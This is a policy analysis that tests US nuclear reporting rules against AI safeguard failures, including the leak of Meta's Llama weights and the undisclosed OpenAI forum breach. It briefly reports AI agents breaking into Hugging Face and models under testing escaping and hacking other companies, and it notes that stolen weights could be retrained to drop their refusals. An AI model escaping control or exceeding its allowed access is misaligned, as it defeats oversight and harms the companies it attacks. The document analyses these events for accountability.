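# Past AI safeguard lapses judged by nuclear reporting rules

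## What nuclear plants must report, and how the rules can be applied to AI

In the United States, the company licensed to run a nuclear power plant, called the licensee, must report accidents to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It must also report weakened defences that have not yet hurt anyone. For example, a licensee that finds serious corrosion in the wall of a reactor vessel must telephone the NRC within eight hours, even if nothing has leaked, and explain the problem in writing within 60 days.

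Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on safeguards, which here means any technical or organisational measures that a developer relies on to prevent harm or theft. Nuclear law gives the word other meanings. Some safeguards protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Others limit who can enter a company's computer systems or edit a chatbot's standing instructions. Between 2023 and 2026, safeguards failed at several companies: the weights of Meta's Llama leaked, an intruder got into OpenAI, Microsoft exposed a token that gave access to a store of files, unauthorized changes altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

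No AI company had to report these lapses to the NRC, so applying the nuclear rules to them is hypothetical. The rules are still a useful standard because they have been applied for four decades and cover in detail failures that cause no harm. California and New York have since adopted reporting laws for AI developers, but there is far less experience in applying them.

### Why the duty begins before an accident

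A reactor keeps its radioactive material behind three physical layers, called the principal safety barriers. The first is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel. The second is the reactor coolant boundary, which consists of the steel vessel that holds the tubes in water and the pipes connected to it. The third is the containment, a massive building that encloses the other two. The barriers are nested so that one can fail without any release, but this also means that people outside the plant can't tell whether one barrier is sound or all three are. The licensee is best placed to know, and it has a financial interest in keeping the plant running.

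In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and the event was a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the operators there had never been given the lesson from Davis-Besse.

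The NRC rewrote its reporting rules in 1983, partly in response to that accident, and the new rules took effect on 1 January 1984. According to the NRC's staff handbook, *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022), the agency uses the reports to respond to emergencies, study problems that several plants may share, follow trends and find precursors of more serious events. It shares what it learns with other plants. The staff also caution that a licensee's first priority is to run the plant safely, and that reporting must not interfere with this.

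Much of this reaches the public quickly. According to *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper to the NRC's commissioners, the operations centre usually enters a telephone notice in a database, emails the staff concerned and posts the notice on the agency's public website by the next business day.

### What must reach the NRC, and how fast

Two sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) require nuclear plants to report events. *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* covers telephone notices, and *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* covers written reports. Both apply to events and conditions from the previous three years, so a licensee that learns today of a serious condition that ended two years ago must generally still report it.

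Several entries in the table below mention technical specifications, the part of a plant's licence that sets the limits within which it may run. These limits include which pumps must be in working order and how long one may be out of service.

| Deadline | Main events |
|---|---|
| One hour, by telephone | The licensee declares an emergency; the licensee deliberately departs from its technical specifications, as the rules allow in an emergency |
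| Four hours, by telephone | The licensee begins a shutdown that its technical specifications require; the reactor trips unexpectedly, or emergency cooling water enters it; the licensee plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about an event that bears on health, safety or the environment |
| Eight hours, by telephone | A seriously degraded plant or principal safety barrier; an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety; a possible loss of a safety function; an unplanned start of certain safety systems; the transport of a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of emergency communications or assessment |
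| 60 days, in writing | Most of the events above, and also operation outside the technical specifications and certain failures with a common cause |

A licensee that has already called under a shorter deadline does not have to call again under a longer one. Much of the table concerns reactor equipment with no counterpart in AI, but five entries can be applied to AI.

The most important clause covers a plant's condition, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". It applies regardless of harm or fault. A barrier can meet the description because of bad welding, old age or an operator's error, even if no radioactive material has escaped.

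Plants must also report an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety. Before a plant may run, the company must work out how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. An unanalyzed condition is a plant state that this safety analysis did not cover. The rule matters for new technology because it covers problems nobody had thought of.

The third clause concerns functions rather than physical layers. It applies to any event or condition that could have kept the plant's systems from doing one of four jobs: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. A flawed procedure or a newly discovered design error counts as much as a broken pump. A single failed component is exempt if duplicate equipment in the same system was ready to do the work. The telephone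 duty applies only if the function was at risk at the time of discovery, while the written duty also covers a loss that the licensee had already fixed.

A licensee that operates a plant in a way its technical specifications prohibit must submit a written report but does not have to telephone the NRC. It need not report trivial breaches, meaning those where the specification was merely administrative, where staff did a routine test late and the equipment then passed, or where the NRC had relaxed the specification before anyone noticed the breach.

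The notice about news releases is meant to keep the NRC from first learning of a safety matter from a newspaper. If a licensee is about to tell the press or another agency about such a matter, it should tell the NRC within four hours.

After the first call, and for as long as the event lasts, the licensee must immediately report any further loss of safety, the results of its own assessments, how well its countermeasures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The last item is clearly relevant to AI systems, because their developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did.

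### The written report

The document due within 60 days is the licensee event report. The text of § 50.73 prescribes its contents in detail. It opens with a short abstract of the main occurrences, the failures that contributed and the important corrective actions. Then comes a narrative clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants in general but has never seen this one. The narrative must give, where they apply:

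- the state of the plant beforehand, and which equipment was already out of order
- dates and approximate times
- the cause of each failure or human error, if known, and how each component failed
- how the licensee found the problem
- how long a disabled safety system stayed out of service after discovery
- the maker and model of each component that failed

After the narrative, the licensee must assess the event's safety consequences. The assessment must state which other systems could have done the job of those that failed. The licensee must also describe its corrective actions, including those meant to make a repeat less likely, and refer to any earlier similar events at the same plant that it knows of. It must give the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions. If the event is unusually complex or significant, the NRC may require more information in writing.

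Two of these items are difficult for a company that would prefer to give a brief statement. The licensee must list earlier similar events, which makes it hard to present the third lapse of a kind as an isolated mistake. It must also assess what else could have performed the function that failed, which means writing down how close the event came to being worse.

### What "seriously" excludes

Neither section defines "seriously degraded" with a number. Licensees turn to the handbook for that, and since September 2024 to the supplement that replaced its pages on this clause, the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, Supplement 2 (2024). Unlike the regulations, the supplement is not binding, but it is the best evidence of what the NRC's staff consider seriously degraded.

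The guidance on nuclear reporting mostly uses examples to show which events plants must report. At one plant, radiation readings suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed. Inspectors then found failed fuel in 136 of the reactor's 157 fuel assemblies. Debris from earlier repair work had worn holes through the metal cladding of about 300 rods. The event was reportable because the failures went well beyond what the plant expected, even though most of the holes were no bigger than a pinhole and the other two barriers that contain radioactive material were still in place.

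In a contrasting case, NRC staff judged that a licensee had nothing to report. During a test for leaking fuel, the licensee confirmed four leaks and suspected twelve more. Further tests and help from the fuel's manufacturer showed that the twelve suspected leaks were not real. Radioactive residue trapped in surface deposits had caused the abnormal readings.

Other, more general exclusions cover normal and expected wear, and steam generator tubes that are due for repair but still meet their limits for strength and leakage. A licensee also need not report missing fire insulation around one set of shutdown equipment if a second set is safe in another fire area. For unanalyzed conditions, the supplement repeats the commissioners' 1983 statement that they did not mean the requirement to apply to "minor variations in individual parameters, or to problems concerning single pieces of ...".

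In nearly all these examples, the limit existed before the event. An engineering code sets the acceptable size of a flaw in a weld, and the plant's own technical specifications set the permissible leak rate of a containment. Applying the word "seriously" sometimes takes judgement, but more often the licensee only has to compare a measurement with a limit it had already accepted. AI developers had few limits of that kind.

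Supplement 2 also defines discovery, which starts the reporting deadline. Discovery is normally when the condition occurs or comes to light. If the licensee cannot readily tell whether the condition is serious, discovery is when it finishes the evaluation establishing that the condition is serious. The NRC made the change because licensees were retracting too many early reports. However, a licensee can now postpone its own deadline by evaluating slowly. NRC staff say only that they expect evaluations to match the potential safety significance of the problem, which is a weak check that depends on inspectors who can see the plant for themselves.

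### Davis-Besse, 2002

Workers found the best-known example of a seriously degraded barrier in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, the plant where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977. The plant was shut down for refuelling, and they were repairing cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. Next to one nozzle they found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, which is at very high pressure during operation. The designers had included the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold pressure.

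Under the current rules, the plant would clearly have had to report the cavity, even though it caused no accident and nobody was hurt. The vessel head is part of the reactor coolant boundary, which is a principal safety barrier, and it had lost the strength the plant relied on. The cavity would have been reportable even though the lining held and the containment around it was sound. The reactor was off when the cavity was discovered, but the duty to report applies whatever the plant is doing at the time. The licensee would have had eight hours to call the regulator after recognising the cavity for what it was. Its written report would have had to explain the cracks and the corrosion, say what could have coped with a rupture, and list similar past events. That list would have been awkward for the licensee, because staff had seen boric acid deposits on the vessel head during earlier shutdowns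 and had not removed all of them.

A case in Supplement 2 shows that the clause also covers less dramatic damage. At a plant that the NRC does not name, six flanges on the control rod nozzles were leaking. When workers took one apart, they found that about half of one section of its supporting ring had corroded away, leaving two of the four bolts in that section with nothing to grip. Although the cause was the slow ageing of gaskets, a familiar kind of wear, the damage was reportable because it exceeded what the engineering code accepts in the coolant boundary.

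Davis-Besse also shows that any reporting rule does little without a duty to inspect. The acid had been at work for years, but the licensee had nothing to report because it had not looked closely enough to find the damage.

### The rule on degraded components

In July 1999, while cutting back its reporting rules, the NRC proposed to go further and require reports about single components. A licensee would have had to report a component whose ability to do its safety job was "significantly degraded" if the same problem could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. For example, a fault in one valve might also affect twenty others like it. The NRC was about to drop an older duty to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, the set of conditions that the plant must withstand, and it still wanted to learn of faults with wider implications.

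The NRC received 27 letters on the whole package: 24 from plant operators, two from their associations and one from a state agency. Most commenters objected strongly to this criterion. They argued that the other criteria would already capture anything significant, and that terms such as "significantly degraded" were unclear, so staff at each plant would interpret them differently. They also said that licensees would have to screen every component failure against the criterion, and that it would produce many reports of trivial events when the package was meant to reduce the number of reports.

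The final rule of October 2000 was a compromise. The NRC described the criterion as "retained, but modified", though little of the original idea survived. A licensee must report in writing any single cause that could have prevented a safety function in two or more trains or channels in different systems. (A train is one of several duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the same job.) Normal wear is exempt, as is a dependency that follows naturally from the approved design. The NRC expected the new wording to produce fewer reports than the old duty on design-basis conditions and to spare licensees from screening every broken part.

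The operators' concern about burden was reasonable, and it applies even more to software, where a large company may find weak components every day. But suppose an AI company finds one exposed access token, a string that lets whoever holds it into a computer system, and has reason to think that its staff have exposed others in the same way. The NRC's 1999 draft comes close to describing that situation. Under the text adopted in 2000, the company would have to report it only if the common cause could have disabled protection in more than one system. Any verdict should follow the 2000 text because it is the law, although it will exclude some AI lapses that the 1999 draft would have covered.

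### The separate rule for cyber attacks

Three of the five AI episodes involve intruders or exposed credentials, which a rule about corroding barriers doesn't fit well. 10 CFR 73.77, which the NRC adopted in 2015, fits them better. Like the barrier rule, it sets reporting deadlines of one, four and eight hours, but it covers attacks.

A licensee has one hour from discovery to report a cyber attack that adversely affected safety, security or emergency functions. It has four hours to report an attack that could have done so but did not, so the rules expressly cover near misses. The four-hour limit also applies to a suspected or actual attack by someone with legitimate access to the protected systems, and to events in the cyber security programme that the licensee has told another agency about, such as the FBI. The licensee has eight hours to report signs that somebody is gathering intelligence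 or preparing an attack. It must also submit a written follow-up within 60 days for attacks in the one-hour class, near misses and insider attacks.

Unlike the barrier rule, this rule also sets a requirement for problems below these thresholds. Within 24 hours of discovering a vulnerability, weakness or failure in its cyber security programme, the licensee must record it in its corrective action programme, the internal system a plant uses to track problems until they are fixed. The licensee does not have to telephone the NRC, but an inspector can ask for the record.

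The rule covers only the digital systems on which safety, security and emergency functions depend, together with the equipment that supports them. A nuclear plant may not have to report an intruder who reads office email. Applying the rule to an AI company first requires deciding which of its systems correspond to the protected ones. The systems that store model weights and the controls over a deployed model's instructions are strong candidates. A staff discussion forum is a much weaker one, even if its contents are valuable to a thief.

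### Rules in motion

The current rule is under revision, and some clauses are more likely to remain than others. In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, petitioned the NRC to remove every telephone notice that does not concern an emergency. NRC staff agreed in part, and in June 2024 Furstenau asked the commissioners to drop six notices, including the one about news releases and the eight-hour notice on safety functions. The staff argued that written reports and resident inspectors would keep the agency sufficiently informed, and estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule. They conceded that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. One staff member refused to concur, in part because the change went against the NRC's principle of openness.

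The notice about seriously degraded barriers was not on the list. The NRC also kept it almost word for word in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.1630 Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*, the parallel rule for plants licensed under the new Part 53. That rule omits the notices about news releases and safety functions.

The 2024 proposal never became a separate rule. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that it was merged into a wider package under Executive Order 14300, a presidential order to reform the agency. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed planned dates of 14 September 2026 for the package's proposed rule and 31 March 2027 for the final rule. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported on 11 September that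 the NRC had proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, which is very probably the same package. The older text applies until a final rule takes effect. A verdict based on the barrier clause is likely to remain valid after the revision, but one based only on a planned news release may not.

### Five questions for an AI lapse

The nuclear rules turn into five questions that one can put to any failure of an AI safeguard.

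1. **Which safeguard did the company rely on, and where is that documented?** A nuclear licensee would point to its licence and its safety analysis. For an AI company the nearest thing is what it had published before the lapse, such as a safety policy, the terms on which it released a model, or a description of its security. If no such document exists, the company's conduct may still show that it relied on the measure, but the verdict is then weaker.

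2. **How far had it failed?** A safeguard is in a degraded condition when it no longer does what the company relies on it to do, whether or not anyone has exploited the weakness. That alone does not make the condition serious. It is serious if the safeguard has lost its function altogether, or has fallen below a limit that the company set for itself.

3. **What protection remained?** The answer counts differently under different clauses. A duplicate in working order excuses a failed component, so a stolen password that is useless without a second proof of identity may not be reportable. An intact containment does not excuse failed cladding. For stolen weights the question is usually short, since the filters on a company's own website do nothing about a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

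4. **When did the company know?** The clock runs from discovery, or from the end of a reasonable evaluation. Public sources often give only the date on which the company spoke, or the date on which a journalist did, and then the best available answer is a range.

5. **What would a report have had to say?** The required contents of a licensee event report serve as a checklist: cause, duration, means of discovery, consequences, remaining protection, corrective actions and earlier similar events. Whatever is on that list and missing from the company's public account is what a report would have added, at least for the regulator.

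The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Notify within hours | A principal safeguard has seriously degraded, the company is in a dangerous state that it never analysed, a safety function is at risk on discovery, or an attack has reached or could have reached protected systems | §§ 50.72 and 73.77; a written report usually follows |
| Report in writing | The company breached its own operating limits, or a safety function was at risk earlier and is now secure | § 50.73, within 60 days |
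| Record internally | A weakness exists in the security programme, but no attack has taken place and no safety function is lost | § 73.77, within 24 hours |
| Not reportable | The fault is expected wear, a single part with a working duplicate, or a failure of something on which safety did not depend | The exclusions in § 50.73 and NUREG-1022 |

If a lapse fits more than one row, the most urgent one applies, as it does at a nuclear plant. A planned news release or a call to another agency can on its own move a safety matter into the first row.

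### Where the comparison is weakest

The AI companies had no licence, technical specifications or agreed list of barriers, so their own published commitments have to stand in for all three. This biases the results against companies that promised more, because they have more limits to breach. A lapse at a company that promised nothing may be classed as "not reportable" even if it was just as dangerous. The clause on unanalyzed conditions has the opposite bias, because nearly everything that happens to a developer with no published safety analysis is unanalyzed. It therefore makes sense to apply that clause only where a company had assessed a risk and events then went beyond what it had assessed.

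AI also has no counterpart to a century of pressure-vessel engineering. Competent security specialists may well disagree about whether an exposed credential left a model "seriously" unprotected, whereas engineers with the same code book will mostly agree on whether a weld is acceptable. The analogy fails physically too, because a licensee can shut down a reactor, repair the barrier and start again, but nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them. An eight-hour deadline may be too long in such a case, and a report within 60 days mainly helps other companies avoid the same mistake.

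The public may not see everything a company reports to a regulator. The NRC posts most event notices within a day, but it can withhold details that would help an attacker, and reports of cyber attacks are the most likely to contain such details. Under these rules, the public would probably have read most of what an AI company had to file about a leak or a botched change of instructions. If the lapse was an intrusion, the regulator might have learned everything within hours while the public learned only that something had happened.

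## The leak of Meta's Llama weights, 2023

In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of a new language model called Llama. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, where anyone could download them. Because the leak was public almost at once, a regulator would not have needed a report to learn of it, but could have used one to learn how it happened.

### From the announcement to the Senate letter

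Llama was a family of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times as large. The largest version was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, two of the best models of the time, neither of which the public could download.

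In *Introducing LLaMA*, its announcement of 24 February 2023, Meta said it was releasing the model under a noncommercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories.

The weights then appeared on the forum 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on Thursday evening, Indian time, which was Thursday morning in the United States. The poster used a torrent, a method of sharing large files in which everyone who downloads also passes pieces to others.

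The poster had also left a working download link in the torrent, apparently the one Meta had sent to an approved applicant. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes as shawwn, found it among the files. The torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours, but with the link he downloaded the model directly from Meta's servers and was trying it out within about 30 minutes. He publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser set to work on a replacement, and about 90 minutes later he had copied all the files to a storage service with free downloads. He assumed that thousands of people got the model from there.

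Meta said little in public. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the company's strategy as a way to "balance responsibility and openness". Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Meta would continue sharing the model with approved researchers. Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official release and found that they matched. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download script. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of Presser's.

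On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. They wanted to know what Meta had done before the release to assess the risk of the model reaching people it had not authorised, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to track copies, and what it had changed since. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers instead of giving them the weights. The full letter is in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

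### What the gate consisted of

The safeguard had two parts, approval and a licence. To get approval, applicants gave Meta an email address and the company vetted them before they could download anything, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. The vetting may have been light. The Decoder pointed to numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without asking much. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the number of people given access also suggests light vetting. The New York Times (2023) reported in December that Meta had released the model to 4,000 researchers outside the company.

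With that many recipients, a leak was likely even if nearly all of them were trustworthy. If each of 4,000 people independently had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance of a leak would be over 98 per cent. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, it would still be about one in three. These individual odds are invented, but they illustrate why the senators could call the leak predictable.

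The licence was also looser than the word "gate" suggests. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* was personal to the holder, ended automatically if the holder broke its terms, and ruled out commercial, military and surveillance uses. But it allowed holders to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own noncommercial research. A recipient who gave the files to a colleague on a joint project may well have kept to the terms, though a public post on 4chan is much harder to reconcile with them.

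Once the files were out, neither part of Meta's access controls could restrict who used them. Weights are ordinary files, and a copy runs on its owner's machine without contacting Meta, so Meta could not switch it off, correct it or see how people used it. A torrent has no central server to shut down. Meta could disable its own link, and GitHub could remove 403 repositories, but this did not affect the copies people had already saved.

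Little else prevented a stranger from misusing the model. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, the data sheet that came with the model, warned that Meta had not trained it with human feedback and that it could therefore produce toxic or false text. The senators noted that Llama would write a message from a supposed son begging for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. Users still needed skill and suitable hardware. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the equipment to run the largest version. But Analytics India Magazine reported that within days, users had a smaller version working on a single consumer graphics card.

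### Was it a safety barrier?

The argument for reporting is that only one barrier stood between the model and the public, and it failed completely. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

One possible argument against reporting the leak is that Meta restricted access to the model as a licensing choice, and safety never depended on the restriction. Meta's conduct gives this some support. The company approved thousands of people, let them redistribute the model for research, and kept the same strategy after the leak. When it acted against copies, it relied on copyright, and its notice to GitHub did not mention danger.

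But Meta had said in February that the terms were there to prevent misuse. It said this of the licence, and mentioned case-by-case approval in the next sentence. The two belong together because a licence binds only those who accept it, and Meta used approval to make sure that everyone with the weights had done so. Its model card also told users not to build applications on Llama without further work on the risks, and Meta could hope to enforce that only against people it knew. By Meta's own account, then, the approval process was at least partly a safety measure, and its weakness is no excuse under the nuclear rules.

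The claim that Llama posed little danger is harder to rebut. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that the models were smaller and less capable than the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that he did not consider their release "an unacceptable risk". The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, had written that people kept predicting a wave of malicious use but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. But Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, foresaw "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that each widely distributed model was another chance that someone would find "a genuinely dangerous feature".

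By June the senators could point to two incidents. People had used Llama to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on Llama, after the chatbot gave wrong and troubling answers. Both incidents were minor, and the second was unrelated to the leak because Meta had given Stanford access to Llama.

The nuclear rules distinguish between a lapse that caused no harm and one that could not have caused any. A reactor vessel is a principal safety barrier only because its contents are dangerous, and a crack in a wall around something harmless would not be reportable. If no one could have done serious harm with Llama, the gate was not a principal barrier. Later events suggest that Llama was roughly that harmless, but Meta had not shown this in March 2023. The tests on its model card covered general ability, bias and toxicity, and none measured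 how much the model would help with fraud or hacking.

A week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported plans for a commercial version. In July, about four and a half months after the leak, Meta (2023) released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to use free of charge in research or business. It wrote of open release that "we believe it's safer", because many outsiders could find and fix problems. If that is right, it is hard to see how the accidental release in March was a safety failure.

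The release of Llama 2 does not excuse the earlier leak, partly because Meta did more safety work the second time. Its staff and outside testers attacked the conversational versions of Llama 2 to find faults, and an acceptable use policy prohibited certain uses. This reason is limited, because Meta also released the underlying model, and the testing it described was of the conversational versions. The stronger reason is that, under the nuclear rules, relaxing a limit excuses only breaches that nobody has yet noticed, and Meta relaxed its limit months after the leak. Llama 2 is good evidence that Meta did not think the first model very dangerous, although the company also had a commercial interest in openness, but it does not change what Meta said it was relying on when the weights leaked.

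By Meta's own account, therefore, the leak is a lapse that a company must report within hours, because a safeguard against misuse had failed completely and had no backup. The case is close, and a reader who gives more weight to the low hazard could reasonably ask only for a written report, on the ground that Meta could no longer keep the weights to approved people, a limit it had set for itself. Meta did have something to report, because its February announcement shows that safety depended at least partly on controlling access.

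The rule on cyber attacks fits less well, since there is no sign that anyone broke into Meta. But the forgotten link was in effect an access token, and for some hours or days it gave strangers access to Meta's file storage.

Meta knew of the leak no later than 6 March, since it had shut off that link by the time Presser described the episode to The Verge that day. It could not have claimed to need a long evaluation, because anyone with the official files could compare the leaked ones with them. The eight-hour call would have been due by 6 March at the latest, and the written report by about 5 May, a month before the senators wrote.

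### What a report would have added

The required contents of a licensee event report cover most of what the senators later asked.

| Subject | What the public had | What a report would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the leak | Presser's account of the download link; Meta would not discuss the origin | Whose link it was, and whether that person leaked the files or lost control of them |
| Recipients and vetting | "Case by case"; the figure of 4,000 came in December | How many people had the weights by 3 March, and what Meta had checked about them |
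| Duration | Meta closed the link within two hours of Presser publicising it | How long the link had worked for strangers, and how many of them used it |
| Tracing of copies | Presser thought that Meta could match the link to a person | Whether Meta tried, and whether it followed the copies any further |
| Risk assessment | A model card on bias, toxicity and misinformation | Whether Meta had estimated the likelihood and the consequences of a leak |
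| Corrective action | Takedown notices; a statement that sharing would continue | Any change to approval, to download links or to plans for later models |
| Earlier similar events | Meta's remark that it had shared earlier models in the same way | Whether any of those had leaked too |

The entry on risk assessment would have settled a dispute over whether Meta had considered the ethics of releasing Llama. The senators wrote that Meta "appears not to have even considered the ethical implication" of the release. That was unfair, because the model card has a section on ethical considerations that names misinformation and offensive content as risks. But all the risks it names concern what the model might write. The card does not cover what might happen if people Meta had not approved got the weights, which was the senators' main point.

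Other developers would have learned most from the entry on tracing. In a newsletter that spring, the Center for AI Safety compared the problem to that of film studios, which mark the advance copies they send to critics to trace leaks. It suggested that AI developers might encrypt weights or hide a distinctive flaw in each copy. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put a unique identifier in the files for this purpose. If so, Meta tested such a scheme on thousands of recipients, and nobody outside the company found out whether it worked.

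### The critics of the senators' letter

Several people who work on or study open-source AI saw the letter as an attack. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that it was "a threat made to open source". He said the senators had proposed no rule, but their letter carried an unspoken "or else". Lawmakers might go on to pressure the platforms that host open models, he said, which would regulate open source without passing any law.

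Two others suspected a competitor's influence. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft, operating through OpenAI, was "running scared". He recalled its hostility to the free operating system Linux in the 1990s, though that history is no evidence of who influenced the letter.

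Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together develops open models, said spammers would not bother with Llama because they had much cheaper ways to write spam. Prakash had helped to build a widely used anti-spam system, so his view on spam deserves weight, but the senators had also listed fraud, malware and harassment. Manning added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since made an even better model available, so the release of Llama had made little difference to the spread of the technology.

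The letter was less hostile than its critics implied. The senators called open-source software and data "an extraordinary resource" and acknowledged the argument that outsiders find flaws. Thierer still had a point about the method, because a public letter from two powerful senators mixing questions with accusations leaves a company guessing at what will satisfy them. A standing duty to report would be less open to his objection, since companies would know in advance what to file and a filing would not imply fault.

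Such a duty would, however, favour companies that promise less. Meta would have had nothing to report if it had posted the weights for everyone in February, as it did with Llama 2 in July, so the duty would give companies a reason not to restrict access. Biderman worried about the opposite reaction, that leaks like this one would make companies less willing to share models with researchers at all.

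### If the weights were those of a leading 2026 model

The case for not reporting a leak fails if the weights belong to a leading model that its developer has not released. The developer could not describe its security as a licence term, because it would have licensed the weights to nobody. It could not call the model harmless either. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped and hacked other companies. Someone with the weights of such a model could run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer also could not argue that the leak had only brought forward the release date, unless it had planned to give the weights away within months.

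The best remaining argument for leniency is that free models are catching up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published in 2026, cites researchers who say that China's embrace of models with downloadable weights is closing its gap with the United States. A thief's advantage would therefore be temporary, but it would still cover the period when defenders of computer systems had the least experience of what the model could do. By the same reasoning, losing a model no better than the first Llama would hardly matter in 2026, when anyone can download a far more capable one.

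The developer of a leading model would therefore have to report a leak by telephone rather than choose between a call and a written report. The call would be due within eight hours if an approved insider had carelessly let the weights out, or within one hour under the rule on cyber attacks if an intruder had stolen them.

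## The OpenAI breach that was not disclosed, 2023

Early in 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details about the design of its AI systems. OpenAI told its staff and its board, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The breach stayed secret for more than a year, so it is a better test of what a duty to report would change than Llama's leak, which was public almost at once.

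### What is known, and from whom

Nearly all the information about the breach comes from one article, which The New York Times published on 4 July 2024 and which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Its sources for the breach were two people who spoke anonymously because they were discussing sensitive company information. They said the intruder copied details from forum discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023.

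The two sources said the executives decided not to tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI has since confirmed parts of this. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had informed its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*). Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) adds that, according to OpenAI, the breach affected no source code repositories, where a company keeps its programs. OpenAI did not mention model weights in that statement. The claim that the intruder never reached the models comes from the two anonymous sources.

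### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. A month before the Times article, he mentioned a security incident in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. A few colleagues and leaders read it, and most told him it was helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, which made them very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

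OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking a document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He called this normal practice at OpenAI and said he had first removed anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him.

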